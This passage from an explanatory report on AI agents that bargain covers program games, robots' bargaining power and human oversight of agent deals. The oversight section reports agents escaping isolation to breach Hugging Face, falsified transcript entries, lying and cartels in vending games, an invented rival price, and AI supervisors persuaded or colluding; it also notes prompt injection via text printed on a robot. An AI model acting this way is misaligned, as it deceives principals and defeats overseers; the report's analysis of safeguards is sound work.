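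If two such programs each have a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating the other, a chain of simulations between them ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies that move, so the real players cooperate too. A program that always defects gets 2.1 on average against this one, slightly more than the 2 for mutual defection but much less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this approach treats programs that act the same in the same way, so an extra space in one program's code doesn't prevent cooperation.

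Simulating a program to check whether it will cooperate can fail, because a program that can tell when it is in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. This is a realistic worry for AI agents, since the models in Andon Labs' vending games reportedly could tell that they were in a simulation.

### Revealing a secret only to someone who reveals theirs

Hidden limits can also prevent a deal, as with the seller who held out for 95 when the buyer could pay only 90. If each had known the other's limit, they could have agreed on 75. But a buyer's agent that reveals its limit first might face a demand for 89.

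DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only if the other program does the same and will carry out the agreed deal. They prove that these programs can reach any efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it.

They give the example of two countries that might go to war over territory. The first country doesn't know how strong the second one's army is, and may offer it too little. Inspectors could establish the army's strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would then profit from a sneak attack, which it wouldn't risk if it had to guess the location. The second country therefore refuses inspections, and if its army is strong, the two fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.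 Conditional disclosure would let the second country admit inspectors on the condition that the first country's program had already ruled out the attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton build their programs on Oesterheld's simulation method. They hide from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so that it can't behave well only when simulated. Because the programs sometimes cooperate at random, a program can still gain slightly by cheating. If the probability of random cooperation is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

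The proof assumes that a program can withhold information but can't fake it. This is plausible for an army that inspectors can count, but less so for a reservation price. A buyer who would pay 90 can tell its agent the limit is 70, and the agent will then accurately report the false limit it was given. Conditional disclosure would work better for facts backed by independent evidence, such as a signed offer from another supplier.

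Sharing code can also reveal an agent's secret limit before any deal is reached, because the limit may be written in the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other's full code inside a secure box and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents.

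### Binding threats and the race to commit

A program that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Suppose the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, and the seller's agent submits an unchangeable program that rejects any price below 95. The buyer's agent reads the code and sees that it can gain either 5 or nothing, so it pays 95. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can work as a threat in bargaining.

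The ability to read a counterpart's program is not always an advantage. In this example, the buyer's agent would have been better off if it couldn't read code and the seller knew that, because the seller would have had no reason to make a threat that the buyer's agent couldn't see.

Each side also has a reason to commit first. If the buyer's agent has meanwhile locked in a maximum price of 65, there is no deal and a surplus of 40 is lost. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a similar case in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Verifying the other's commitment takes time, so both can be bound before either learns that the demands add up to 120%.

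*Boomerang*, an online post about such races, proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decided. This would catch accidental clashes, but it would do less to stop an agent that deliberately makes an unreasonable demand and is willing to confirm it.

Binding promises that help a buyer and a seller can also harm people outside the deal, so a regulator may want to prevent them. Two sellers whose programs enforced a price floor would have a cartel that neither could cheat, and their customers would lose the price cuts that cheating occasionally brings. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another's work could agree not to report anything. In their experiments with formal programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation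 increased as the programs learned more about each other. They conclude that designers may want to limit what such agents can know about one another.

### Making a clash less costly

If two sides can't agree on who should give way, they may still agree to make a clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves everyone at least as well off as before, no matter how the agents would have bargained.

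In their example, two countries claim the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative who can demand it or yield:

| | Demand | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, their armies fight. The countries don't know what their representatives will do, and each may expect its own representative to win, so neither will accept a fixed division in advance.

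However, the two countries can both instruct their representatives to come without an army and to act as if the outcome where both demand the desert were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoff table as before and should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. The other outcomes stay the same.

If each representative makes a demand with a probability of one quarter, which is an equilibrium of this game, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. Under the new instructions, each country gets 1.

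The representatives have to treat the harmless clash as if it were a war. If they valued it at its real payoff of 1, demanding would always be the better choice, so both would demand. A country would also gain by secretly sending an army. Each side's instructions must therefore depend on the other's, so they still need programs or contracts that both can check.

Later work makes the method easier to apply. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs keep their original demands and switch to a better outcome only if those demands clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can verify afterwards, which should be easier than checking in advance what an agent values.

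*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one of its games, the players get −9 each if neither gives way, 3 each if both do, and 5 and 1 if only one does. In the improved version, these payoffs become −2 each, 4 each, and 5 and 3, respectively. To reach 5 and 3, the players use an option that gives one of them 8 and the other nothing, and the first then pays the second 3. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements available much more often.

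All of this assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. That is reasonable for an ideal player, but language models can change their answers when somebody rewords a question. A model that has read that a clash will be harmless may bargain harder, regardless of the −3 in its instructions. An experiment could test this by giving the same model both versions of the game many times and comparing how often it makes a demand in each.

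### Can language models play these games?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls program games a natural model for dealings between AI agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton are more cautious. A neural network's commitments may lie in its weights, where another company's agent may be unable to find them. An agent would also have to show that the code it shared is the code that will run. In 2023, they thought neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for their scheme.

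A language model can get around the problem by writing a short program that plays on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time when the strategies' names were removed and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced by a random string, so it wasn't simply recognising famous strategies by their names.

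This is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the more common answer would already score above 50%. The question was also easier than a negotiator's. A firm needs to know whether another program will cooperate with its own, which may be much more complicated than a partner that always cooperates. Newer models probably read code better than o4-mini, but even an error rate of a few percent would be a problem for an agent that risks its principal's money on the answer.

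The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an older model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the two agents each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of the game. The programs could read each other's code while playing. Before the next stage, each agent saw its opponent's code and the results, and could rewrite its own program. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

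Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others were also told to avoid deception, and a third group was told to deceive wherever it helped, including through misleading code. All three types generally did best against the honest agents. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the honest ones but did not substantially outperform their opponents overall.

The programs used the other side's code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works without reading any code, because it can punish a cheat in the next round. The experiment therefore doesn't show that language models can solve the data-swap problem, which has only one round. A better test would give them a single round and compare how often they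 cooperate with and without access to each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the types with above-average payoffs became more common, and found that readable code did not guarantee that honesty would win. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents could sustain itself, but so could one of deceptive agents. In a second game, where players move around a grid to collect coins, the agents that cared only about their own payoff took over.

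### Reading the code or being a copy

Two agents that run on the same model may seem to have a simpler way to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument that two rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to an arithmetic problem. If so, the players will either both cooperate or both defect, and each should cooperate because that is better for both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and decision theorists still dispute it.

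The argument also works only if the players follow it. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy of betraying one another. Duclaux and colleagues cite a case that points the other way. In reports on how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But if they all had the same goal, they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, which requires each player to pursue its own payoff.

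A buyer's agent and a seller's agent usually have opposing interests. Even if they run on the same model, they have different roles and instructions, so they won't necessarily make the same choice. When two copies of Qwen negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 70% of the surplus. CliqueBot would correctly treat them as different programs if it compared their instructions as well as their weights. If it compared only the weights, it would cooperate with a copy that was instructed to cheat.

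Being copies of each other can still help two negotiators guess how the other side thinks, for example how many refusals it takes before the other side lowers its price. Both can do this, so neither gains a clear advantage. Reading the code that will carry out the deal is more useful, because it can show whether the other side will pay on delivery. A firm could let a language model negotiate and put only the payment into a short program that both sides can read.

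## Does it matter whether the agents have bodies?

A delivery robot can enforce a deal without a court or a shared program by holding on to the parcel until the other side pays. Besides acting on the physical world, an embodied agent may sense its surroundings directly, and it may look and sound present to whoever it deals with. These abilities don't always go together. An animated face on a screen, for example, looks present but can't lift a box.

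### Do people give in more to a robot in the room?

Most research on presence tests how people react, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI agents deal with one another. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 60 people searched radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach told them how they had done. Whenever a participant asked to stop practising and take the test, the coach urged them to continue, up to four times, in words adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was either beside the participant or on live video.

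After first asking to stop, participants kept going for 936 seconds on average with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with a coach on video. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and presence accounted for about 7% of the variation that the type of coach left unexplained. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from zero to about eight minutes. Both averages include the human coach, who made far more difference than presence did. People kept going for 1,292 seconds with her, 574 with Nao and 588 with the Roomba. Nao looks much more like a person than a Roomba does, but both robots used the same synthetic voice and script.

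Human likeness seemed to matter a little more in *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism*, where participants said they were more likely to follow a recommendation from a human-like robot than from a tablet. The type of device accounted for about 4% of the variation. But these participants only reported their intentions, whereas Haring and colleagues timed actual behavior.

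*Too good to be true* (2024) gives a clearer comparison between people and robots. A human or a robot, in person or on a screen, offered people a free cookie, sometimes with $2 as well. When a human offered just the cookie, appearing in person rather than on a screen multiplied the odds of acceptance by 5.46. The published estimates imply that acceptance rose from about 25% to 65%. For the robot, it rose from about 50% to 61%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

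Reviews of the wider literature disagree. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. People responded in much the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen and to an animated character, so Li attributes the difference to the robot's presence rather than its body. However, Li compared the direction of the effects and did not calculate their average size.

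Two later meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, found no significant effect of physical presence. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* covers 30 studies with 1,944 people and reports an average correlation of 0.07 between a robot's physical presence and people's acceptance of it (margin of error −0.02 to 0.16). Even a correlation of 0.16 would explain less than 3% of the variation in acceptance. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on how human a robot seemed, how socially present it felt or how engaged people were with it. It concludes that on-screen robots are a workable substitute in research, but its margins of error are wide enough to include a moderate effect. Neither analysis measured persuasion itself, and results varied a lot between studies, so physical presence may still matter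 in some situations.

### A counterpart that reads only text

Physical presence may have no effect on another agent, even if it affects people. *The virtual and the physical* argues that physical and virtual bodies put people in different frames of mind. But a language model that receives only text gets the same input whether the sender is a robot at the door or a program in a data centre. Either could write that it is standing outside the warehouse, so the counterpart has to check that claim as it would check a quote from a rival supplier.

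A model that processes images or voice does receive some of these cues. An image shows a robot's size and distance, and a recording carries the speed and tone of its voice. The model might react as people do, since it learned from human material, or it might react to details that people would ignore, just as meaningless padding made an argument more persuasive to models. Images also allow another form of prompt injection, because a robot could have an instruction printed on its casing, in view of the other agent's camera.

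None of the experiments above tested an AI counterpart, so these effects are speculative. A simple test would deliver the same wording of an offer as text, in a calm voice, in an urgent voice, or with a picture of a robot. Even if the voice or picture changed the result, the advantage wouldn't require a body, because software can generate both.

### Cars that negotiate over who goes first

The most developed experiments on embodied agents that negotiate in language involve simulated self-driving cars. In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) placed two to eight cars on conflicting routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each car's software turned its sensor data into a short description of its position, speed and intention. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, read the descriptions from nearby cars and wrote messages such as a request to yield. A separate program kept steering each car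 during the conversation, so the car didn't have to stop and wait.

Only cars whose planned paths might conflict negotiated with each other. After each round, an evaluator calculated from the planned paths how safe and efficient the result would be, and a language model judged whether all the cars had agreed. The cars received this feedback before the next round. The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and also built a version that followed fixed traffic rules. A task counted as a success only if the cars finished their routes without any penalty:

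| How the cars coordinated | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 13 |
| Negotiation without selecting the relevant cars | 0 |
| Negotiation among the relevant cars | 65 |
| The same, with feedback on safety and efficiency | 74 |
| The same, with feedback on agreement as well | 80 |
| Fixed traffic rules | 72 |

Fixed rules produced most of the improvement over no negotiation. Conversation alone did worse than the rules, and did better only when the evaluator checked the plans. When the system didn't select the relevant cars, they kept stopping and completed only about 10% of their routes.

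The advantage over fixed rules was also smaller than it appears in the table. Both methods succeeded in 72% of tasks at intersections, and negotiation was barely ahead when lanes merged (92% against 90%). The main difference was in lane changes, where negotiation succeeded in 50% of tasks and the rules in 25%. The results for the other systems in the comparison are consistent with a total of 46 tasks, only eight of them lane changes, so negotiation would have succeeded in four lane changes and the rules in two. Weighting the three categories by these task counts gives negotiation an overall success rate of about 77%, while Liu and colleagues report 80%. At 77%, negotiation would have solved two or three more tasks than the rules.

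Negotiation may still help most with lane changes. Traffic rules give one car priority at most junctions, but they offer less guidance when two cars driving side by side want to swap lanes.

*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix a common failure in which each car proposes a single plan, sticks to it and expects the others to yield. Its cars consider several plans in each round and review why earlier rounds failed. The share of negotiations that reached a valid agreement rose from 34% to 86%. Success on the driving tasks improved much less, from 80% to 81% on otherwise empty roads and from 63% to 67% with pedestrians and cyclists.

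A larger negotiating model did not help. When Huang and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter model in the older system with a 7-billion-parameter one, the system's driving score for lane changes went from 59.21 to 59.15. This suggests that the surrounding software mattered more than this difference in size. Capability may still matter, since both models are small and the comparison probably rests on the same eight tasks.

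Negotiations with the new method took 9.5 seconds on average, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 130 metres. The steering program keeps the car under control during that time, and the delay lowered the driving score by only about 3% in the merging tasks. But there were serious failures, including a collision between two cars and a run in which a car had covered 4% of its route when time ran out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation leaves out much of what real roads involve, such as faulty sensor readings, slow connections and the variety of human drivers.

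A more important limit for bargaining is that the cars in both studies worked towards the best combined result. None had a reason to exaggerate its hurry to get the others to let it through, as a delivery company's car might. The experiments therefore measure coordination and provide little evidence about who would gain if the cars' owners had competing interests.

These studies also can't isolate the effect of a body, because none of them compares an embodied agent with a disembodied one that uses the same language model. In both driving systems, the model that wrote the messages worked from text descriptions, much as a disembodied agent bargaining over office supplies would.

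### What direct sensing adds

A body with sensors can give an agent information that its counterpart would rather hide. Suppose a buyer's robot inspects a used bike and finds a cracked frame. The buyer's reservation price drops, and the seller's agent can no longer pass the bike off as new. An agent that relies on the seller's photographs might miss the crack.

Reliable information about the frame helps the buyer, and it could also come from an independent inspector or a camera that the buyer controls. In a small example from driving, Liu and colleagues used a public test with long routes and let the surrounding cars transmit their intentions to the car under test, without changing how those cars drove. The car scored 81.5, compared with 73.2 for the best system without such messages. Liu and colleagues credit the messages, although the systems also differed in other ways. If they are right,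 the gain came from other cars' reports rather than the car's own sensors.

The other cars in that test were truthful. A rival might lie, but it can't simply invent the readings from an agent's own sensors. The rival can also observe the agent, and a robot that moves slowly or keeps heading for a charger may reveal that its battery is low.

### A low battery as a bargaining weakness

A low battery matters because it gives a robot more to lose by waiting. Suppose two delivery robots from different firms meet, each carrying a parcel for the street where the other is going. Swapping parcels would save the firms $10 in total, and the robots have to agree how to divide the savings. If they take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, the split depends on how patient each robot is, as measured by its discount factor, δ.

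Call the robots A and B, and let A make the first offer. Let x be the share A can get when it is A's turn to propose, and y the share B can get when it is B's turn. If B refuses A's offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ_B × y to it now. A therefore has to offer B exactly that much, which leaves A with x = 1 − δ_B × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_A × x. Substituting this for y gives A's share:

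x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

If both robots have plenty of charge and a δ of 0.99, A gets 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. Suppose instead that B's battery is low, and each round of waiting uses charge that it needs for other deliveries. If its δ falls to 0.90, A gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. B's firm receives 83 cents of the $10 instead of almost $5. B would get only 92 cents even if it made the first offer.

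Faster bargaining doesn't remove B's disadvantage either. Suppose a round takes one minute in this example, and the robots speed up to one round per second. Both robots then lose much less value per round, but B still loses it about ten times as fast as A, so A still gets about 91%.

A low battery is a serious weakness for B only if it hurts B much more than A. If B shuts down completely, A loses the deal too. With a 10% risk of a shutdown in each round, on top of the ordinary 1% loss from waiting, both robots have a δ of about 0.89, and A's share drops to about 53%.

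The formula also assumes that A knows how much B loses by waiting and that B has no other way to get the parcel delivered. If B can hide its battery level, A may not realise how much it could demand. If B's firm can send another robot cheaply, that outside option limits how bad a deal B has to accept.

Software agents can face the same pressure. A buyer's agent has a low δ if its principal's factory will run out of parts on Friday, even if the agent itself never gets tired. Liang and Xu's agents had no bodies, but the patience written into their instructions was still the largest influence on how they divided the surplus.

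### Possession and enforcement

A robot that physically controls an object or a space has power over whether a deal goes ahead. It can refuse to release a parcel, block a loading bay or, if it is a car, move into a junction so that other cars have to brake. Those cars can see that it is committed without reading its code. But two cars may do this at once and collide, which would do more harm than a failed negotiation over a bike.

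Software can have similar power if somebody gives it control over something valuable. A program can hold a payment until the goods arrive, and an agent with access to an electronic lock can keep a warehouse shut. A robot that can pick up a parcel but has no authority to withhold it gains no bargaining power from that ability. In Project Deal, the agents couldn't carry anything, and their owners exchanged the goods themselves.

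A body also brings limits that software doesn't have. *Appearance* (2021), a survey of how robots and virtual characters look, notes that motors limit how fast a robot can move, while an animated character has no such limit. A robot can also be in only one place, so one waiting at a customer's door may miss a delivery elsewhere. These limits affect bargaining because they make delay more harmful to the robot or reduce its other options. The effect most specific to a body is the influence of physical presence on people, and the evidence that robots have this influence is mixed.

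An experiment could test whether a robot's body affects bargaining beyond the disadvantages it creates, such as a need to settle quickly. The same model would bargain on behalf of a real robot with a low battery and, separately, a program whose instructions make delay equally harmful. The messages and the power to enforce a deal would be the same in both cases. If both got the same terms, the harm from waiting would explain the robot's weakness, and its body would have no further effect.

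## Can people still oversee what their agents agree?

A firm that sends an agent to bargain usually counts on its staff to step in if something goes wrong. This only works if people can follow the exchange, notice a bad result, and rely on the agent to stay within its limits. Where people can't keep up, the firm may rely on another AI to monitor the exchange. There is evidence against all three assumptions, and against relying on a second AI. Researchers and companies have proposed safeguards, but each gives up some of the speed or flexibility that makes agents attractive.

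### Following thousands of messages

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. At 30 seconds each, a person working eight hours a day would need about 73 days to read them. The investigators had six days on site, so they left most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis.

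The volume doesn't explain why OpenAI let the messaging continue. METR did not establish the reason because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary with the same title. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for these tests.

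According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. So people had seen part of the problem and misjudged it, and more alerts alone would not have fixed that.

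CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause is probably the more useful change, because at July's average rate the agents would have sent about 280 more messages in half an hour.

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws lessons from this and two other incidents. A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Something in their shared situation may cause copies of a model to all go wrong at once. Groups that escape control may tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit others. Anderson admits that the evidence for the last point is mixed, since the agents in July kept to the narrow aim of passing their test.

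His last lesson, the most important for bargaining, is that training agents to defer to one another may make them collude too easily, while training them to resist exploitation may make them exploitative. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed the lying and cartels in the vending-machine games partly on training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8.

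### Approving only the large deals

People who can't read everything their agents agree can still approve the most important deals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends human approval for purchases above a set value. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote the framework at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026 without committing the government to follow it.

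They also describe how approval can become meaningless. Reviewers who mostly see good decisions begin to trust the software too much, and repeated requests tire them until they approve without thinking. Eventually they may lose the skills to judge a deal.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a day, and checking one properly takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 96 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 904 unchecked. If the agent overpays by $2.45 each time, which is what a weaker model cost buyers in Project Deal, the firm loses about $2,200 a day on the unchecked purchases. If the firm reviews only purchases above $1,000, a seller that learns this can ask for $990, and a cheap contract may escape review even if it is almost impossible to cancel.

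Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that people also review actions that are irreversible, unusual or uncertain. The firm would cap each reviewer's workload and slow or pause its less important agents when the queue gets too long. It could also plant bad deals in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, to check whether approval still works at the end of a busy day.

Requiring a person's approval causes delay, and a seller may find another buyer while the agent waits. But the requirement can also help in bargaining, because an agent that really can't pay more than $1,000 without approval has a believable reason to refuse a higher price.

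A cooling-off period lets people check a deal after their agents have agreed to it. The agents can bargain at full speed, and their principals then have, say, a day to cancel. But the seller has to hold the goods for that day, and the buyer can use the time to look for a better offer, so sellers would probably charge for it. A cooling-off period also doesn't protect a buyer who doesn't realise that the deal is bad.

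### Noticing a bad result

People in Project Deal rated weaker agents' deals just as fair as stronger agents' deals, so a principal's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their agent negotiated. The usual safeguard is to keep a record of the exchange. A record can show that an agent revealed its budget or accepted the first offer, but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

Records are also harder to use when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. In the next, several organisations agree on common rules, as in an online marketplace. In an open environment, such as the public internet, an agent may meet others that haven't agreed to any common rules. A single firm can apply fewer of the controls itself at each successive tier.

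In one example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent both record an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July. The records match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree in advance on units and date formats.

For other disputes, Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign its part of a shared log so that nobody can change it without being noticed. They point out that a signature shows only that the company stands by its record, not that the events took place. The agents' own records may be false too. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the July incident contained falsified entries, though all of those it found were small tests and easy to spot.

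A firm could check whether its agent gets good prices by sending a random half of its purchases through a different agent and comparing the results. If prices for comparable goods typically vary by about $10 (one standard deviation), the firm would need about 260 purchases with each agent to detect a difference of $2.45 reliably. That is easy for a large buyer but impossible for someone selling one bike. Even the large buyer would get worse prices on half of its purchases during the trial.

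Private individuals may need someone else to test their agents. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and also a test of whether they have understood their clients. Since the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which books their owners would prefer, the test of understanding might catch more problems than the certification.

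### Putting the limits in a signed mandate

Agents have bought goods above their budgets even when clearly instructed not to. A limit can also change while an agent is bargaining. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Days into the negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A second check just before committing would have prevented this and taken almost no time.

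A mandate sets out such limits in writing, and a digital signature lets the other side verify that they come from the principal. Anthropic has considered such documents, according to accounts based on the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). NDTV Profit, relaying the report, writes that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. The company is working on what it calls "negotiating norms", which would cover how often an agent should consult its user and how it should judge other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious. The information comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

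Lawyers' rules might help with agents' lies. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The commentary exempts statements about what a client would accept, since negotiators don't usually take these literally. By that standard, an agent could claim that its principal won't pay more than $900 when the real limit is $1,000, but it could not invent a rival supplier's price, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. However, such rules would apply only to Anthropic's own agents, and an agent that follows them may do worse against one that doesn't.

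Clubic compares the signed document to a mandate in French civil law, under which a representative may use only the powers the client has granted. The comparison has limits, because an AI agent isn't a person and can't be held responsible for a breach. A signed mandate also doesn't stop an agent from breaking it, so the seller or a separate program has to check the deal against the mandate and refuse anything outside it.

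If the seller does the checking, it learns the buyer's limit and can charge that amount. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money, without revealing the figure behind it. A buyer's agent could use one to prove that $955 is within its mandate. But a seller that could ask about unlimited prices could find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,000 in ten questions by halving the range each time. So the agent should answer only once, about the final price.

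Mandates also make agents less flexible. An agent allowed to buy 100 chairs at up to $80 each must turn down an offer of 120 better chairs at $75 each unless somebody anticipated the offer or is available to approve it.

### Letting a rule set the price

A stricter safeguard takes the final price out of the agents' hands. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by the technology company in which the agents may search and talk, but an ordinary program sets the binding price. The buyer's side gives this arbiter a fixed mandate with a secret maximum, B. The seller's side submits a sealed bid with its minimum, S, which comes from ordinary code rather than its language model. The arbiter also knows the catalogue price. It takes the lower of B and the catalogue price, which we can call U, and allows a deal only if S is no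 higher than U. The price is then:

price = (U + S) / 2

This is Nash's solution from the beginning of the report, except that the arbiter rounds down to a whole cent. In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's minimum is $910, and the buyer's maximum is $1,000, so U is $1,000 and the price is $955. If the buyer's maximum were $900, there would be no deal. The buyer still has to approve the offer before any money moves.

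The arbiter prevents purchases above the maximum, and a more persuasive agent can't get a better price from it. But either side can still gain by misstating its limit, as Cognizant acknowledges. If the buyer enters $940 instead of $1,000, the price drops from $955 to $925. If the seller also enters $960 instead of $910, the limits no longer overlap, so the arbiter can't set a price and the two sides lose a $90 surplus.

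The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bidding in 1983. Suppose each side's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and neither knows the other's. In the equilibrium they found, both sides misstate their limits, and trade happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. The parties get about 84% of the surplus that honest bids would have produced. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule could do better in this case, so a cleverer arbiter wouldn't help.

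Cognizant mentions that prices can leak information, but with this formula a single deal can reveal the buyer's limit almost exactly. A seller that bid $910 and sold at $955 can work out that U was 2 × 955 − 910, or $1,000. Since this is below the catalogue price, it must be the buyer's maximum. If the same buyer returns with the same maximum, the seller can bid $999.

The arbiter considers only price, so it can't find the slow-delivery deal that made both sides better off in the earlier example. Any change in requirements means starting a new transaction. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter, and trade stops if the arbiter fails. It seems best suited to standard goods, where price is nearly all that matters. Cognizant has shown that the mechanism can work in a demonstration, but not that competing companies would agree to use it.

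### When the supervisor is also a language model

For contracts with many terms, a firm may want a supervisor that understands language, either a person or another AI. An AI can keep up with the volume, but it may be open to persuasion. In earlier experiments, models were persuaded to give up correct answers.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 bad deals, and a supervising model correctly objects to 90 of them. Each time the agent explains a deal, it has a 30% chance of persuading the supervisor to withdraw its objection. After one explanation per deal, 63 objections remain. After three, only about 31 remain, so about 69 of the bad deals go through even though the supervisor initially objected to most of them.

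The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. It will defend a deal that it sincerely believes is good. And if developers reward agents in training for getting deals approved, the training will favour whatever arguments work on the supervisor. Anderson warns that adding another model to grade the behaviour won't solve the problem, because agents still have an incentive to misbehave more subtly, or to collude to hide their misbehaviour from the grader.

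A firm could stop the agent from replying and show the supervisor only the contract and the mandate. That would remove the agent's most direct way to persuade the supervisor, but the supervisor would also block good deals because it never hears the reasons for them.

METR's investigation shows that an AI supervisor can lose its independence even when no one argues with it. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been deceptive. The investigators asked another AI agent to check, and it suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out. They also say they could not have done the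 work in the available time without AI.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so in some cases a model was reviewing copies of itself. Two supervisors that each miss 10% of bad deals will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Anderson therefore recommends supervisors from a different model family. This is more expensive, and it doesn't fully solve the problem because models from different companies can have similar weaknesses.

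### The case for debate

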